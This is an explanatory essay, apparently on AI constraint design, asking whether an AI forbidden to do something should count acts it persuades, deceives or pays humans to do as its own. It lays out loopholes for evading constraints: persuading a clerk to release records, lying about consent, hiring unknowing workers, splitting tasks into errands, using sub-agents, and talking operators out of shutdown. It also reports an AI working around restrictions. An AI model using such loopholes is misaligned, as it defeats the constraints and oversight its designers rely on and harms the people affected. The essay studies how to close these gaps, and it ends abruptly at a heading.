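# Should an AI bound by strict constraints treat acts it persuades people to do as its own?

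## Why a ban on the AI's own acts leaves persuaded acts uncovered

In moral philosophy, a constraint is a rule that forbids a kind of act even when the act would have better results. Rules against killing and torture are the usual examples. Some designers of AI systems want to build in such rules, so that an advanced AI would refuse certain acts however useful it judged them to be. But an AI that can talk might obey the rule "never do X" and still persuade a person to do X. One proposed remedy is for the AI to treat the persuaded person's act as its own. Whether this is a good remedy depends partly on why people want such rules and whose acts the rules cover.

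### Whose acts a constraint covers

*Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021) defines constraints as rules that prohibit an action even when performing it is the only way to prevent more actions of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives a standard example of a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. Someone who judges acts purely by their results must approve of killing the one if the killing has no other relevant effects, but a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, forbids it. Most deontologists would forbid it even if it were the only way to stop other surgeons from killing five people.

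A ban on the AI's own acts is agent-relative. It forbids each agent to do X itself but doesn't require the agent to minimise how often anyone does X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the duty as one to "keep our own agency free of moral taint". Suppose a hospital's AI may never release a patient's records without the patient's consent, and it learns that a careless employee is about to release five files. It could prevent this only by releasing one file itself. An AI with the goal of minimising releases would release the one. An AI under the agent-relative constraint would not, and the constraint by itself would give it no duty to stop the employee by other means if it had any.

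*Consequentializing Constraints* distinguishes an outright ban on an act from an instruction to minimise one's own performances of it, ranked above minimising everybody's. If the AI could break the rule once today to avoid breaking it twice tomorrow, the outright ban would forbid today's breach and the instruction to minimise would require it. The choice between them hardly matters for persuasion, because both cover only what the agent itself does.

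Some philosophers think the agent-relative reading is a mistake. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that a constraint can give everyone the same aim, for example that nobody should kill in order to prevent more killings. The blog post *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) argues against the agent-relative reading with an example. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Ard, a bystander who believes in agent-relative constraints, shouts "Push!" at the would-be pusher, but declines when invited to do it himself because he thinks killing would be wrong. Anders, who thinks the constraint is everyone's concern, instead yells in protest and perhaps tackles the would-be pusher.

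Ard does look bad, but Anders is an uncomfortable model for an AI. An AI charged with ensuring that nobody releases a file has a reason to watch the clerks and to lock them out of the system when it distrusts them. Few hospitals that want an AI not to release records itself are asking for that. A designer can therefore prefer the agent-relative form without settling the dispute in ethics, but the AI may then behave like Ard. A constraint against killing does not settle whether Ard may shout. According to the post, the shout might itself be impermissible, and an agent-relative view need not justify encouraging others to do wrong.

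### The safety case for absolute constraints

Engineers already work with rules of this kind. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), an agent that learns from rewards still tries to collect as much reward as it can, but norms rule out some ways of doing so. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) lists privacy, consent and the protection of third parties among the aims that may need to be hard or nearly hard constraints, which filter the available actions before the system weighs anything else. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours. Its reason is that bright lines can make a model more predictable and easier to test, though it concedes that rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

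*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues on safety grounds for absolute constraints, which no amount of good can outweigh. The argument does not require anyone to believe that absolutism is the true theory of ethics.

He starts from what an observer should infer when an AI wants to do something terrible, such as kill millions of innocent people. Either its designers would, on reflection, want this too, or the AI's goals have gone wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose the first possibility has a prior probability of one in a million and the second one in a hundred. Once the observer learns that the AI wants the killing, faulty goals are about ten thousand times more likely than a correct insight. A flat prohibition therefore almost never blocks anything the designers would have wanted.

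The same prohibition covers an AI whose values are, in a sense, working as intended. An AI that maximises wellbeing might find that it could replace humanity with a far larger population of happier beings. Barrington considers training it to believe that humans are worth more than any such population, but rejects the idea because a false belief in a capable reasoner will spread into its other beliefs. An AI under an absolute duty can keep believing the truth about value and still refuse to replace humanity. Absolute constraints would also let a system keep learning after its release without trying out catastrophic acts even once. They would help with shutdown too, because the AI may prefer that nobody press the off switch as long as it recognises a duty not to interfere with the switch and to comply once someone presses it.

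An absolute rule needs some way of handling risk. If the AI may never take any risk of killing, it cannot drive a car. If the rule forbids only certain killing, the AI may gamble with lives. Barrington's answer gives each outcome two scores, a deontic weight *d* (how far the agent has kept or broken its duties) and an ordinary value *v*. For each act *a*, the AI works out two expectations over the possible outcomes *o*:

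*D(a)* = Σ *P(o | a)* · *d(o)*  and  *V(a)* = Σ *P(o | a)* · *v(o)*

It rounds *D(a)* to the nearest multiple of a number *n* that depends on the context, and picks the act with the best rounded score. It uses *V(a)* only to break ties.

Suppose one killing weighs −1 and *n* is 0.1. A drive to the shops with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone scores −0.000001, which rounds to zero, so the AI may go if the trip is worth it. An act with a 30% chance of killing someone scores −0.3, and no benefit can make it preferable to an act that scores zero. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people scores −1,000. Barrington rounds the expectation rather than the probability because a rule that ignored all tiny probabilities would treat the drive and the risk to a billion people alike. He also notes that an agent could split one certain killing into many small risks that each round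 to zero, so he suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk.

### A model trained on deontological principles

Barrington's paper contains no experiments. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did train models on a deontological text, though to study how ethical training generalises, not whether constraints are safe. They first trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, to be helpful with no regard to safety, then trained each copy of it on one of four short "constitutions". The deontological one has ten articles. Article II strictly forbids murder, torture and coercion. Under Article IX, which states agent-relativity almost word for word, an agent may not break a constraint even to prevent similar or greater violations by others, since its duty is to keep its own agency "untainted".

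A larger model made the training data by criticising and rewriting harmful answers in light of the constitution. Each copy then learned from 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm in the "broad" version, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the "narrow" versions. The researchers measured how often each model gave harmful help on 240 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and how often it agreed with statements typical of different ethical theories.

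| Model | Harmful responses | Agreement with deontology | Agreement with utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only starting model | 92.1% | 63% | 61% |
| Deontological, broad | 6.3% | 63% | 16% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 22.8% | 96% | 35% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 10.2% | 94% | 60% |

The training also reduced harmful answers on topics it had left out. The model trained only on examples about illegal acts gave harmful answers to 15.2% of requests for misinformation, down from 90.7% for the starting model. The effect on professed ethics was more mixed. Broad training did not change agreement with deontology, and its effect came from lowering agreement with utilitarianism.

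These results give little reason to prefer constraints to other kinds of ethical training. The constitution that tells the model to judge acts by their consequences reduced harmful responses to 7.8%, which Del Pinal and colleagues report was not significantly different from the deontological figure. One based on Aristotle's virtue ethics reduced them to 4.4%. The tests also don't cover persuasion. In a HarmBench request, a user who already wants to do harm asks for help, and the model passes by refusing. Nobody checked whether a model that refuses to do something would try to get a person to do it.

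### The delegation loophole

In the hospital example, a clerk named Dana can access the records and send them out. The AI's rule is that it never releases a record without consent. If the AI persuades Dana to send a file without consent, Dana has released the record, so the AI hasn't broken its rule. This is the delegation loophole, in which an agent forbidden to do something is still allowed to get someone else to do it.

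Barrington's formalism shows that if a ban covers only the AI's own releases, it permits persuasion and can even make it the AI's best remaining option. Deontic weight measures how far the agent has kept its own duties. If the AI's only relevant duty concerns its own releases, an outcome in which Dana releases the file has a weight of zero, whether the chance that she does so is 1% or 99%, so the rounding never applies. Every message the AI might send to Dana therefore ties on deontic weight, and expected value breaks the tie. If the release would serve the AI's mission, the AI will choose the message most likely to get Dana to release the file.

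One of Barrington's proposed training schemes has the same weakness. It splits the system into a maximiser, which suggests acts, and a vetoer, which blocks any that are too likely to break a duty. The maximiser learns which acts the vetoer will pass. If the vetoer checks only for releases by the AI, it won't block a well-judged note that persuades Dana to make the release.

He warns in a footnote that a ban on killing might lead an AI to make people's lives so miserable that they kill themselves. He expects a system to be "motivated to find loopholes" in its duties, so he asks for precise wording. The shutdown duties need equally precise wording, because an AI forbidden to interfere with the off switch might still talk the operator out of pressing it, unless persuasion counts as interference.

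Designers who look to moral philosophy for a better wording will find several accounts of when an agent is itself involved in an evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets these out, and they disagree about cases like Dana's. Some deontologists look to intention. On their view, an AI that sets out to get the file released is already in breach, but one that merely foresees the release may not be. Others look to causation and hold that helping someone else to cause an evil is not causing it. On their view, a person whose family is under threat may drive terrorists to where they will kill a policeman, but may not kill the policeman himself. If persuading Dana is more like driving the terrorists than killing the policeman, the loophole stays open. Still others require both intention and causation, which leaves at least as much uncovered.

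Another account holds that our agency is involved whenever our choices could have made a difference. This would close the loophole completely, but it would also make the AI answerable for every release it foresaw or failed to prevent, and the encyclopedia calls the view "worrisomely broad". The narrower accounts leave room for what the legal scholar Leo Katz named "avoision", the legalistic dodging of a duty by changing how one brings something about. An AI that optimises hard within the letter of its rules could easily do this.

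### Dana's file and four candidate rules

A single case makes the differences between these accounts easier to see. A research team wants a patient's file, but the patient has not consented. The AI, whose mission includes helping research, judges that releasing the file would be useful. Dana knows there is no consent, except in (D), where the AI deceives her about it.

- (A) Dana asks whether the file would help the team. The AI truthfully answers that it would, foreseeing that she may release it.
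- (B) Nobody asks. The AI volunteers true facts about the study in order to get Dana to release the file.
- (C) The AI picks the true facts that favour release and leaves out the contrary ones, such as the team's ability to manage without this file.
- (D) The AI lies, telling Dana that the patient has signed a consent form.
- (E) The AI leaves Dana out of it and pays a stranger, who does not know what the file is, to pass it on.

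An induced act is one that a person chooses to do and would not have done without the AI's words or offer. Dana's sending the file is an induced act in any of these cases where she would not have sent it without the AI's words. In (A) it may well be unclear whether she would have sent it anyway, since she was already thinking about the file when she asked. The stranger in (E) also chooses to act, for the money, but does not know that the act releases a medical record.

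An attribution rule is a design rule that counts some or all of the acts an AI induces as its own when its constraints are applied. Two of the four candidates below are attribution rules.

1. The AI counts every induced act as its own, so it may not get a person to do anything that it may not do itself.
2. The act stays with the person who chose it, much as in law the voluntary intervention principle normally relieves an earlier actor of responsibility for harm that a later person's free, informed act brings about.
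3. The AI answers only for how it influences people, so it may not manipulate them, that is, deceive them or bypass their reasoning, whatever they then do.
4. The AI counts an induced act as its own only where it is a much stronger persuader than the person it is talking to.

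## The case for counting persuaded acts as the AI's own

An AI that may never release a patient's record without consent can break the rule by sending a command to the hospital's records system. It can also bring about the same release by sending a message that persuades Dana to do it. Either way, the AI produces some text, and the rest happens outside it. A full attribution rule would count every induced act as the AI's own. The case for it is that Dana's free choice should not matter to the constraint. The most detailed argument for this view is about human beings.

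### The symmetry argument

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that one person can be fully to blame for what another freely does. He compares two cases. In "Testimony", Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, whose death Omar believes was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth so that Omar will kill Mouzone, knowing there is a 0.8 chance that this will work. Omar feels a desire for revenge that he could resist, freely decides to act on it, and shoots Mouzone dead. In "Lone Killer", Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 chance of success, and kills him.

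Blomberg starts from the few things people control directly, such as deciding to speak or flexing a finger. He gives five conditions that are together enough to make someone responsible for such an act, and two more that make them blameworthy for it:

1. They control the act directly.
2. They know what they are doing.
3. They know its moral significance.
4. They can feel and understand moral sentiments such as guilt and indignation.
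5. The desires behind the act are their own, and do not come from manipulation that bypassed their reasoning.
6. The act is morally wrong.
7. It shows ill will, indifference or lack of concern towards others or towards morality.

Nobody directly controls a bullet once it has left the gun, so we need a principle to explain why the shooter is responsible for the death as well as for pulling the trigger. Blomberg adapts one from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. Under this principle, someone who is responsible for an act is also responsible for an outcome, and for bringing it about, if they intended and foresaw that the act would probably cause that outcome in roughly the way it then did. A parallel principle applies to blame.

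Stringer can meet all seven conditions whether he fires the gun himself or gets Omar to kill by talking to him. In both cases he intends the death and correctly foresees how it will come about. If he is a poor shot, talking to Omar may even be more reliable. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is as much to blame for the killing in Testimony as in Lone Killer. Omar is also fully to blame, because blame is not a fixed amount that the two of them must divide. Counting a release against the AI therefore does not reduce Dana's blame, which is a first answer to the worry that attribution treats people as unfree.

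The argument assumes that people can be responsible for how things turn out and not only for what they try to do. Blomberg does not defend this assumption, though he thinks the two cases might still match without it. He also does not claim that Stringer *killed* Mouzone in Testimony, since the word may not cover killing through someone else's free act. A designer who writes "never release a record" therefore can't rely on the argument to stop the AI from persuading a person to release one, and has to state in the constraint that persuaded acts count as the AI's own.

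An AI may well fail the fourth condition, because it is unclear whether any AI can feel guilt or indignation. But that would count equally against blaming it for a release it made by command, and designers constrain those releases without first deciding whether an AI can be blameworthy. To constrain persuaded releases too, they need only accept that persuasion and command are alike in this respect. Barrington's safety argument also applies equally to both, since a wish to kill millions is as much a sign of faulty goals when the AI plans to persuade someone else to do the killing.

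### Free will and control

Some philosophers deny that anyone can cause another person's free act. If the killing was up to Omar, they say, Stringer's words did not cause it. Blomberg replies that this would make ordinary life hard to understand, since people regularly get strangers to give them directions by asking. A cause need not make its effect unavoidable. Suppose Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poisoning leads to a death, but Stringer is still a poisoner if Omar withholds the antidote. Omar can also act freely and still be predictable to Stringer, who knows what Omar fears and values.

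Blomberg rejects a milder objection, that Stringer has only a lesser kind of responsibility, like that of a drunk driver who loses control of the car and kills pedestrians. The driver is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Blomberg thinks the driver is less blameworthy because the driver was only reckless, not because the responsibility goes back to an earlier act. Someone who got drunk in order to run people over would be fully to blame, and Stringer is more like that person.

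The objection from control is harder to answer. Omar, unlike a gun, might notice a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Marius Usher holds that responsible agents control results robustly, meaning their intentions would still have produced the result if circumstances had been somewhat different. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold people responsible for a result only if their behaviour was its most robust cause. In Testimony, that cause is probably Omar's own intention.

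Blomberg points to killers who would lack robust control and yet be plainly responsible. One murders people with Rube Goldberg machines, contraptions so complicated that the slightest disturbance could upset them. Another example, adapted from the philosopher Alfred Mele, is Diana, a supremely intelligent being who assembles a zygote so that the man it becomes will decide, thirty years later, to kill. Almost any change in the world would ruin her plan, but she knows that no such change will occur. Blomberg concludes that responsibility depends on intention and foresight, and that robustness matters mainly because it makes foresight easier. Diana is the weaker example because, unlike the contraptions, her design may deprive the man of his freedom, and Blomberg admits that the case would then not directly support his thesis.

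An AI may also have more control than Stringer. If Dana refuses, the AI can try the next clerk, so the release may be robust even though the outcome of any one conversation is not. Blomberg quotes the philosopher David Lewis's remark that someone much better at predicting delicate chains of events can kill in ways that others cannot.

Blomberg then compares telling the truth with telling a lie. In "Deception", the beloved really did die by accident, and Stringer fabricates evidence against Mouzone. Many people will hold Stringer responsible when Omar kills Mouzone. But Stringer can foresee Omar's reaction just as well when he tells the truth, and he intends the same death. The lie may reduce Omar's blame, but Blomberg sees no reason why it should increase Stringer's blame for the killing.

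This view conflicts with the law, since Stringer would go free in Testimony under every legal system Blomberg knows of. Blomberg accepts that this may be good policy, because a court can seldom establish afterwards what a speaker intended or foresaw. An AI applying a constraint to its own next message has better access to those facts than a court does, but the engineers who must check whether it applies the constraint properly may have no such advantage.

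### Authorisation and joint agency

Other philosophers accept that people can be responsible for someone else's free act, but they ask for more than intention and foresight. As Blomberg describes their views, David Atenasio requires the first person to have authorised the second to act on their behalf. Eric Wiland requires a form of joint agency in which the second person takes direction from the first. Daniel Story looks for cases where the second person acts directly on the first person's intention, which continues to regulate what the second person does.

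These views fit a gang leader who orders an underling to kill, but they fit Dana's file badly. The AI would plausibly be responsible for the release in (E), because the stranger took its money to act on its behalf. Dana never agrees to act for the AI or to take direction from it, so on these tests alone the AI would be responsible for nothing in (A) to (D), not even the lie about the consent form. An AI that wanted to exploit this gap would only have to avoid giving orders.

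An agreement may also not matter in itself. Blomberg (2024), in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, discusses Saba Bazargan-Forward's example of an athlete who hires a man called Goon to maim her rival. Goon promises to do it but forgets, and later maims the rival because she insulted him in the street. For Bazargan-Forward, the promise is still in effect, so the athlete is accountable for the attack's purpose of helping her win. Blomberg objects that her purpose played no part in what Goon did. If that is right, an agreement matters because of what it leads people to do, and well-chosen facts can lead them to do the same things. Bazargan-Forward himself allows that someone who talks another person into a theft may be accountable for it as an intended outcome of the advice.

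### Aim, foresight and causation

An attribution rule covers more or fewer cases depending on what connection it requires between the AI and the act. Let X be the forbidden act and *m* a message or offer from the AI.

- *Aim version:* the AI counts a person's doing X as its own if it chose *m* in order to bring X about, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.
- *Foresight version:* the AI counts it if it expected *m* to make X substantially more likely, whether or not it wanted X.
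- *Causation version:* the AI counts it if the person would not have done X without *m*, whatever the AI wanted or expected.

Blomberg's principle for extending responsibility to an outcome requires both intention and foresight, so his argument supports the aim version. He finds it plausible, but doesn't argue, that someone who recklessly or negligently leads another person into wrongdoing is also partly to blame. This view gives the foresight version some support, but nothing he says supports the causation version.

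Designers can say that an AI has an aim without assuming that it has a mind. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts treat what a system optimises for as a proxy for intent, and its own predictions, such as confidence scores and logged warnings, as a proxy for foresight. They want to trace fault to the people who built or deployed the system, but designers could use the same evidence. A rough test of aim is whether the AI would have sent the same message if it had expected no effect on the release. In (A), an AI that routinely answers such questions truthfully would have given the same answer. In (B), it would have had no reason to write to Dana.

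The table applies each version to the five variants, on the assumption that the AI expects its approach to work in (B) to (E).

| Variant | Aim | Foresight | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Truthful answer to Dana's question | Not counted | Counted if the AI expects the answer to make release much more likely | Unclear, since Dana may have sent the file anyway |
| (B) True facts, volunteered to get the release | Counted | Counted | Counted if the facts tipped her decision |
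| (C) Only the facts that favour release | Counted | Counted | Counted if the full picture would have stopped her |
| (D) Lie about the consent form | Counted | Counted | Counted if she would have refused without the form |
| (E) Payment to an unknowing stranger | Counted | Counted | Counted, since the stranger acts for the money |

In (D) and (E), the person does not know that the release lacks consent, so the rule has to define X by what happens to the file. If the rule covered only people who knowingly released a record without consent, the AI could evade it by lying to them.

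The causation version is the least usable. Suppose the AI tells Dana when the canteen opens, she meets a researcher in the queue, and he talks her into sending the file. She would not have sent it without the AI's message, so under this version sending it counts as the AI's own act. An AI could follow this rule only by guessing at the remote effects of its messages, so in practice the rule would depend on what the AI can foresee.

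Barrington's scoring gives the foresight version a precise form. If an induced release weighs −1, and the message does not make release less likely, then the deontic score of the message is

*D(m)* = −[*P*(X | *m*) − *P*(X | no message)]

Suppose the AI rounds to the nearest 0.1. A truthful answer that raises the chance of release from 30% to 34% scores −0.04, which rounds to zero, so the AI may give it. An answer that raises the chance to 90% scores −0.6, so the AI would have to prefer silence, and some honest advice would be lost. If a killing is also weighted at −1, Testimony and Lone Killer both score −0.8, provided Mouzone would otherwise have lived. If persuaded acts were not attributed to the AI, Testimony would score zero.

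Under the aim version, the AI applies this penalty only to messages that fail the test of aim, so the truthful answer in (A) receives no penalty, however likely Dana is to act on it. This version is easier to defend but also easier to game. An AI could make a habit of answering every question about research files at length and with enthusiasm because doing so leads to releases. Each answer would look like routine helpfulness, so the designers would have to test the habit as well as the message.

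### The rule for lawyers

American lawyers already work under a rule of this kind. The American Bar Association's *Report to the House of Delegates* includes Rule 8.4(a) of its model rules of professional conduct, under which a lawyer commits misconduct by breaking the rules, by knowingly helping or inducing someone else to break them, or by breaking them "through the acts of another". A comment published by Washington Courts gives the example of a lawyer who instructs an agent to do something forbidden on the lawyer's behalf.

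Another rule, 4.2, bars a lawyer from discussing a case with an opposing party who has a lawyer, unless that lawyer permits it. In a ruling quoted in *III. Undercover Activities*, an investigator working for the company Arctic Cat's attorneys had spoken to such a person, though the attorneys themselves had not. The court held the attorneys responsible because a lawyer may not send an investigator to do "that which she herself is forbidden to do".

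Clients are treated differently because opposing parties may generally talk to each other directly. The D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 385* allows lawyers to advise and assist clients with such contact where the client is legally entitled to it. According to a summary by the law firm Stinson, a 2011 ABA opinion allows the lawyer to help with the substance of the message even if the lawyer suggested sending it. In the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Opinion 11-03* (2011), a client wanted to sell real estate on which his sister had an attachment, a legal hold. His lawyer could advise him to urge his sister to lift it, but could not personally hand her a release document without her lawyer's permission.

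The legal profession does not count every act a lawyer induces as her own. A lawyer may prompt a client to have a conversation that she may not have herself, because the client is entitled to have it. She violates Rule 8.4(a) when the other person acts as her agent, or when she induces someone to break the rules.

An AI rule modelled on this would forbid persuading Dana to send the file without consent, because she is not entitled to do so. In other cases it would be narrower than full attribution. Suppose the hospital's AI may never delete a record, but the records manager may delete duplicates. Full attribution would stop the AI from persuading her to delete one, while the lawyers' rule would allow it. That is a good reason to prefer the lawyers' version. Its record among lawyers is better evidence that people can state and apply such a rule than that an AI would follow it, since lawyers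 can lose their licences for breaking it.

### AI agents that hire people

Variant (E) is now easy to imagine. RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post errands and pay people to run them. More than 776,000 people have signed up, according to a platform figure cited in JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026 and used account identifiers to work out how each was posted. People had posted 204 through the ordinary website. The other 99, or 32.7%, came through two software channels: 52 through keys that let software post directly, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

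Two coders then independently judged which listings posed a security risk. Their agreement was strong, at 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They sorted the risky listings into six classes: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, bypassing login codes, and referral fraud. One listing offered $60 an hour for someone to attend job interviews under another person's profile. One automated system posted seven listings for workers to phone a public library and send the answers to a web address, where software collected them. The median price across all listings, including harmless ones, was $25 per worker. The researchers later wrote seven simple screening rules that would have flagged 52 listings, only one of them wrongly.

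These figures show that the channel exists, but not how often an AI decides to use it. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a person can post through a software key, and the impersonation listing came through the ordinary website. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation but doesn't show whose idea the tasks were. Fewer than 3% of the 12,049 advertised places had been filled. The coders also applied the risk labels generously, marking as security-relevant a request to meet a man at a door in Barcelona with a cold soft drink.

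A later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), found fewer agents in 779 task listings from 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. The platforms labelled the requester as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72. These labels may miss many agents, because in February RentAHuman had marked all 99 listings posted by software as human. Of the listings labelled agent or bot, 75.0% asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of those labelled human. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis because the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names.

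Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers what the law could do if an AI agent hired people to carry out the parts of a crime. Under English law, someone who unknowingly carries out a crime for another person is an "innocent agent", and the other person counts as the perpetrator. In an old case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, not his wife, of murder. If an AI takes Saunders's place, there may be nobody to convict, because it has neither legal personhood nor a guilty mind.

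Krook considers whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker would be liable in each of five scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, for a user who set out to commit a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew or intended or on whether they were negligent, and nine are no. Five of those nine are for the AI itself, which no court could convict in any scenario, so the tally makes the gap in liability look wider than it is. But in some cases no human is liable either, and a constraint inside the AI may then be the only rule that applies to whoever planned the crime.

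Splitting a task into errands also creates a problem for attribution. The JURIST commentary gives the example of an agent told to find out everything about someone's daily routine. It pays one worker to note when the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to record which car is parked outside. No single errand breaks a rule, so the AI would find no breach even if it counted each one as its own. To find one, it would have to apply the constraint to the whole plan and ask whether it may do alone what the workers do for it together.

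A constrained AI would also need some inclination to look for such routes. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A set of Anthropic case studies is closer to Dana's case and includes agents steering a human coworker and coaching a human proxy.

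### When the persuaded person persuades others

Suppose the AI persuades Dana, and Dana persuades her colleague Erik, who sends the file. If the AI wanted Dana to recruit someone, Erik's release of the file was part of its plan, and under the aim version it counts as the AI's own act. If the AI wanted only Dana's help and she recruited Erik on her own to send a second file, that release doesn't count.

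Blomberg limits Stringer's blame in a similar way. If Omar kills with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, Stringer is not to blame for the brutality. By the same reasoning, an AI that set out to get one file released would not be responsible for the release of the ward's other files if Dana unexpectedly sent those too.

The foresight version has no such natural limit. Along a single chain the AI's share does fade. If each person has a 0.8 chance of persuading the next, the chance that the message gets as far as a second person is 0.64, and by the fourteenth it is about 0.04, which rounds to zero on the scale used above. But people talk to more than one colleague. Suppose everyone who sends a file persuades *r* others, on average, to send one. A single induced release then leads to

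1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

releases in total, as long as *r* is below 1. That makes two releases if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. At 1 or above the number grows until the hospital runs out of clerks. An AI that wrote a persuasive public essay on sharing medical data could find itself answerable for a movement.

The intermediaries may also be other AIs. Krook describes agents that create sub-agents, which then hire people, and he expects each layer to make it harder to show that the original user intended or foresaw the crime. A rule that covered only an AI's own messages to people would leave the same gap, because the AI could have a sub-agent that knew nothing of the plan do the persuading. The aim version can close this gap by covering every intermediary in the plan, human or not. The AI doesn't need to know who they will be. If it tells Dana to ask around, intending that somebody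 send the file, it is responsible for Erik's release of the file even if it has never heard of Erik.

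## The case for leaving the act with the person who chose it

If Dana sends the file without consent, most people would say that Dana released it. English and American judges reason in much the same way when one person's free choice comes between another person's act and a harm. An AI that followed this reasoning would count only its own releases against its constraint, and would treat whatever Dana decides after listening to it as her responsibility. An old legal doctrine supports this rule, as does the moral idea that people who can reason for themselves should answer for what they do.

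### The voluntary intervention principle

*Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) quotes the classic statement of the doctrine from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*. The first person to act is normally not criminally responsible if a second person then intervenes freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts. The second person must also intend the harm or recklessly risk it, and must not be acting in concert with the first.

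The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* sets out the theory behind this. A cause must be something without which the harm would not have happened. Of the conditions that pass this test, only free, informed human acts and abnormal coincidences can be causes. Such an act causes a harm only if no other free act or coincidence comes in between. Suppose a man sets a bomb against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill a guard. He lights the fuse and leaves, but it goes out. A stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. Under the standard doctrine, the bomber has not legally caused the guard's death.

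Nobody persuaded the stranger, whereas the AI persuaded Dana. According to the encyclopedia, for courts to treat a later act as breaking the causal chain, the later person must be a responsible agent who acts voluntarily, not under threat, and is highly culpable, usually because they intended the harm. They must also act independently of any motive the earlier person supplied. Dana may well fail this last test. Her act would not break the chain if the AI gave her the wish to help, but the motive was her own if she was already keen to help researchers and the AI only told her about a study. Most persuasion falls somewhere between these cases, because a good persuader finds out what people already care about and builds on it.

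The principle also requires the later act to be informed, and Dana's act in (D) and the stranger's in (E) are not. An AI that followed the principle would count both releases as its own, just as the court in Saunders's case treated the poisoning as his rather than his wife's. So a rule that leaves acts with the people who choose them doesn't allow the AI to lie to Dana about consent. It does allow (A), usually (B), and probably (C), where Dana knows there is no consent and lacks only some facts about how much good the release would do.

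### Kadish and Moore on free choices

A man who recklessly causes a death can be guilty of manslaughter. If he recklessly helps someone else to cause one, he is usually guilty of nothing, because complicity usually requires an intent to help. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) asks what could justify the difference. One possible justification is that people would hesitate to do ordinary, lawful things if they had to answer for the crimes of others, but Kadish points out that the law already punishes recklessly caused harm without stopping ordinary activity.

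Kadish also doesn't think that the difference comes down to probability. A driver takes a car with bald tyres and bad brakes over a mountain road in winter, skids and kills someone. The accident would not have happened without a sudden rainstorm, a drop in temperature and a hitchhiker at the roadside, but we don't blame the driver any less for that. Yet when a father lends his car keys to a daredevil son who he knows has not learned to drive, and the son kills someone, most people feel that the father deserves less punishment than the son. Kadish traces this feeling partly to individualism, the belief that other people's wrongs should not limit what we may lawfully do, and partly to a view that human actions cause things but are not themselves caused.

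Kadish explains the view more than he defends it. He says he does not find it convincing "on a rational level" and suspects it is a product of evolution. But he thinks the law would lose public acceptance and compliance if it strayed too far from such deep-rooted perceptions. That is a reason for caution in criminal law, but an AI's constraints do not depend on the public's willingness to obey them.

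The ethic Kadish describes also makes an exception for intentional help. A person is not responsible for another's crimes unless he "made them his own by intentionally helping another commit them". On this view, an AI that volunteers facts to get Dana to release the file has made that release its own. So the tradition that supports leaving acts with the doer comes close to the aim version of attribution in (B) and (C).

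In *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore rejects the common argument that accomplices cannot cause a harm because the main offender's act intervenes. He puts it among the "bad reasons" for thinking that accomplice liability has nothing to do with causing harm, and he recognises a class of "truly causal" accomplices. Hart and Honoré relied on the idea that a person, not any earlier event, starts a new chain of causes. Bazargan-Forward thinks that Moore and others have sufficiently criticised this idea, and he adds that belief in free will doesn't require it. Nearly all philosophers who think that free choices are undetermined still accept that other people can influence what a person takes into account when choosing. He names Duns Scotus and Jean-Paul Sartre among the few who denied this.

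The prison bomb case is also evidence against explaining the doctrine by human freedom, because the answer is the same if lightning relights the fuse. In both versions the bomber's plan has failed and something out of the ordinary revives it. But when the AI sets out to persuade Dana to send the file and she sends it, its plan has worked.

Some of Moore's critics do not want to restore the old doctrine. Gardner, in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, agrees with Moore that some wrongs consist in causing harm, but argues that accomplices contribute to harm in more varied ways than his account allows. If Gardner is right, a designer could accept that the AI contributed to Dana's release of the file, deny that contributing is the same as releasing it, and write a separate rule for contributing.

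### The Millian Principle

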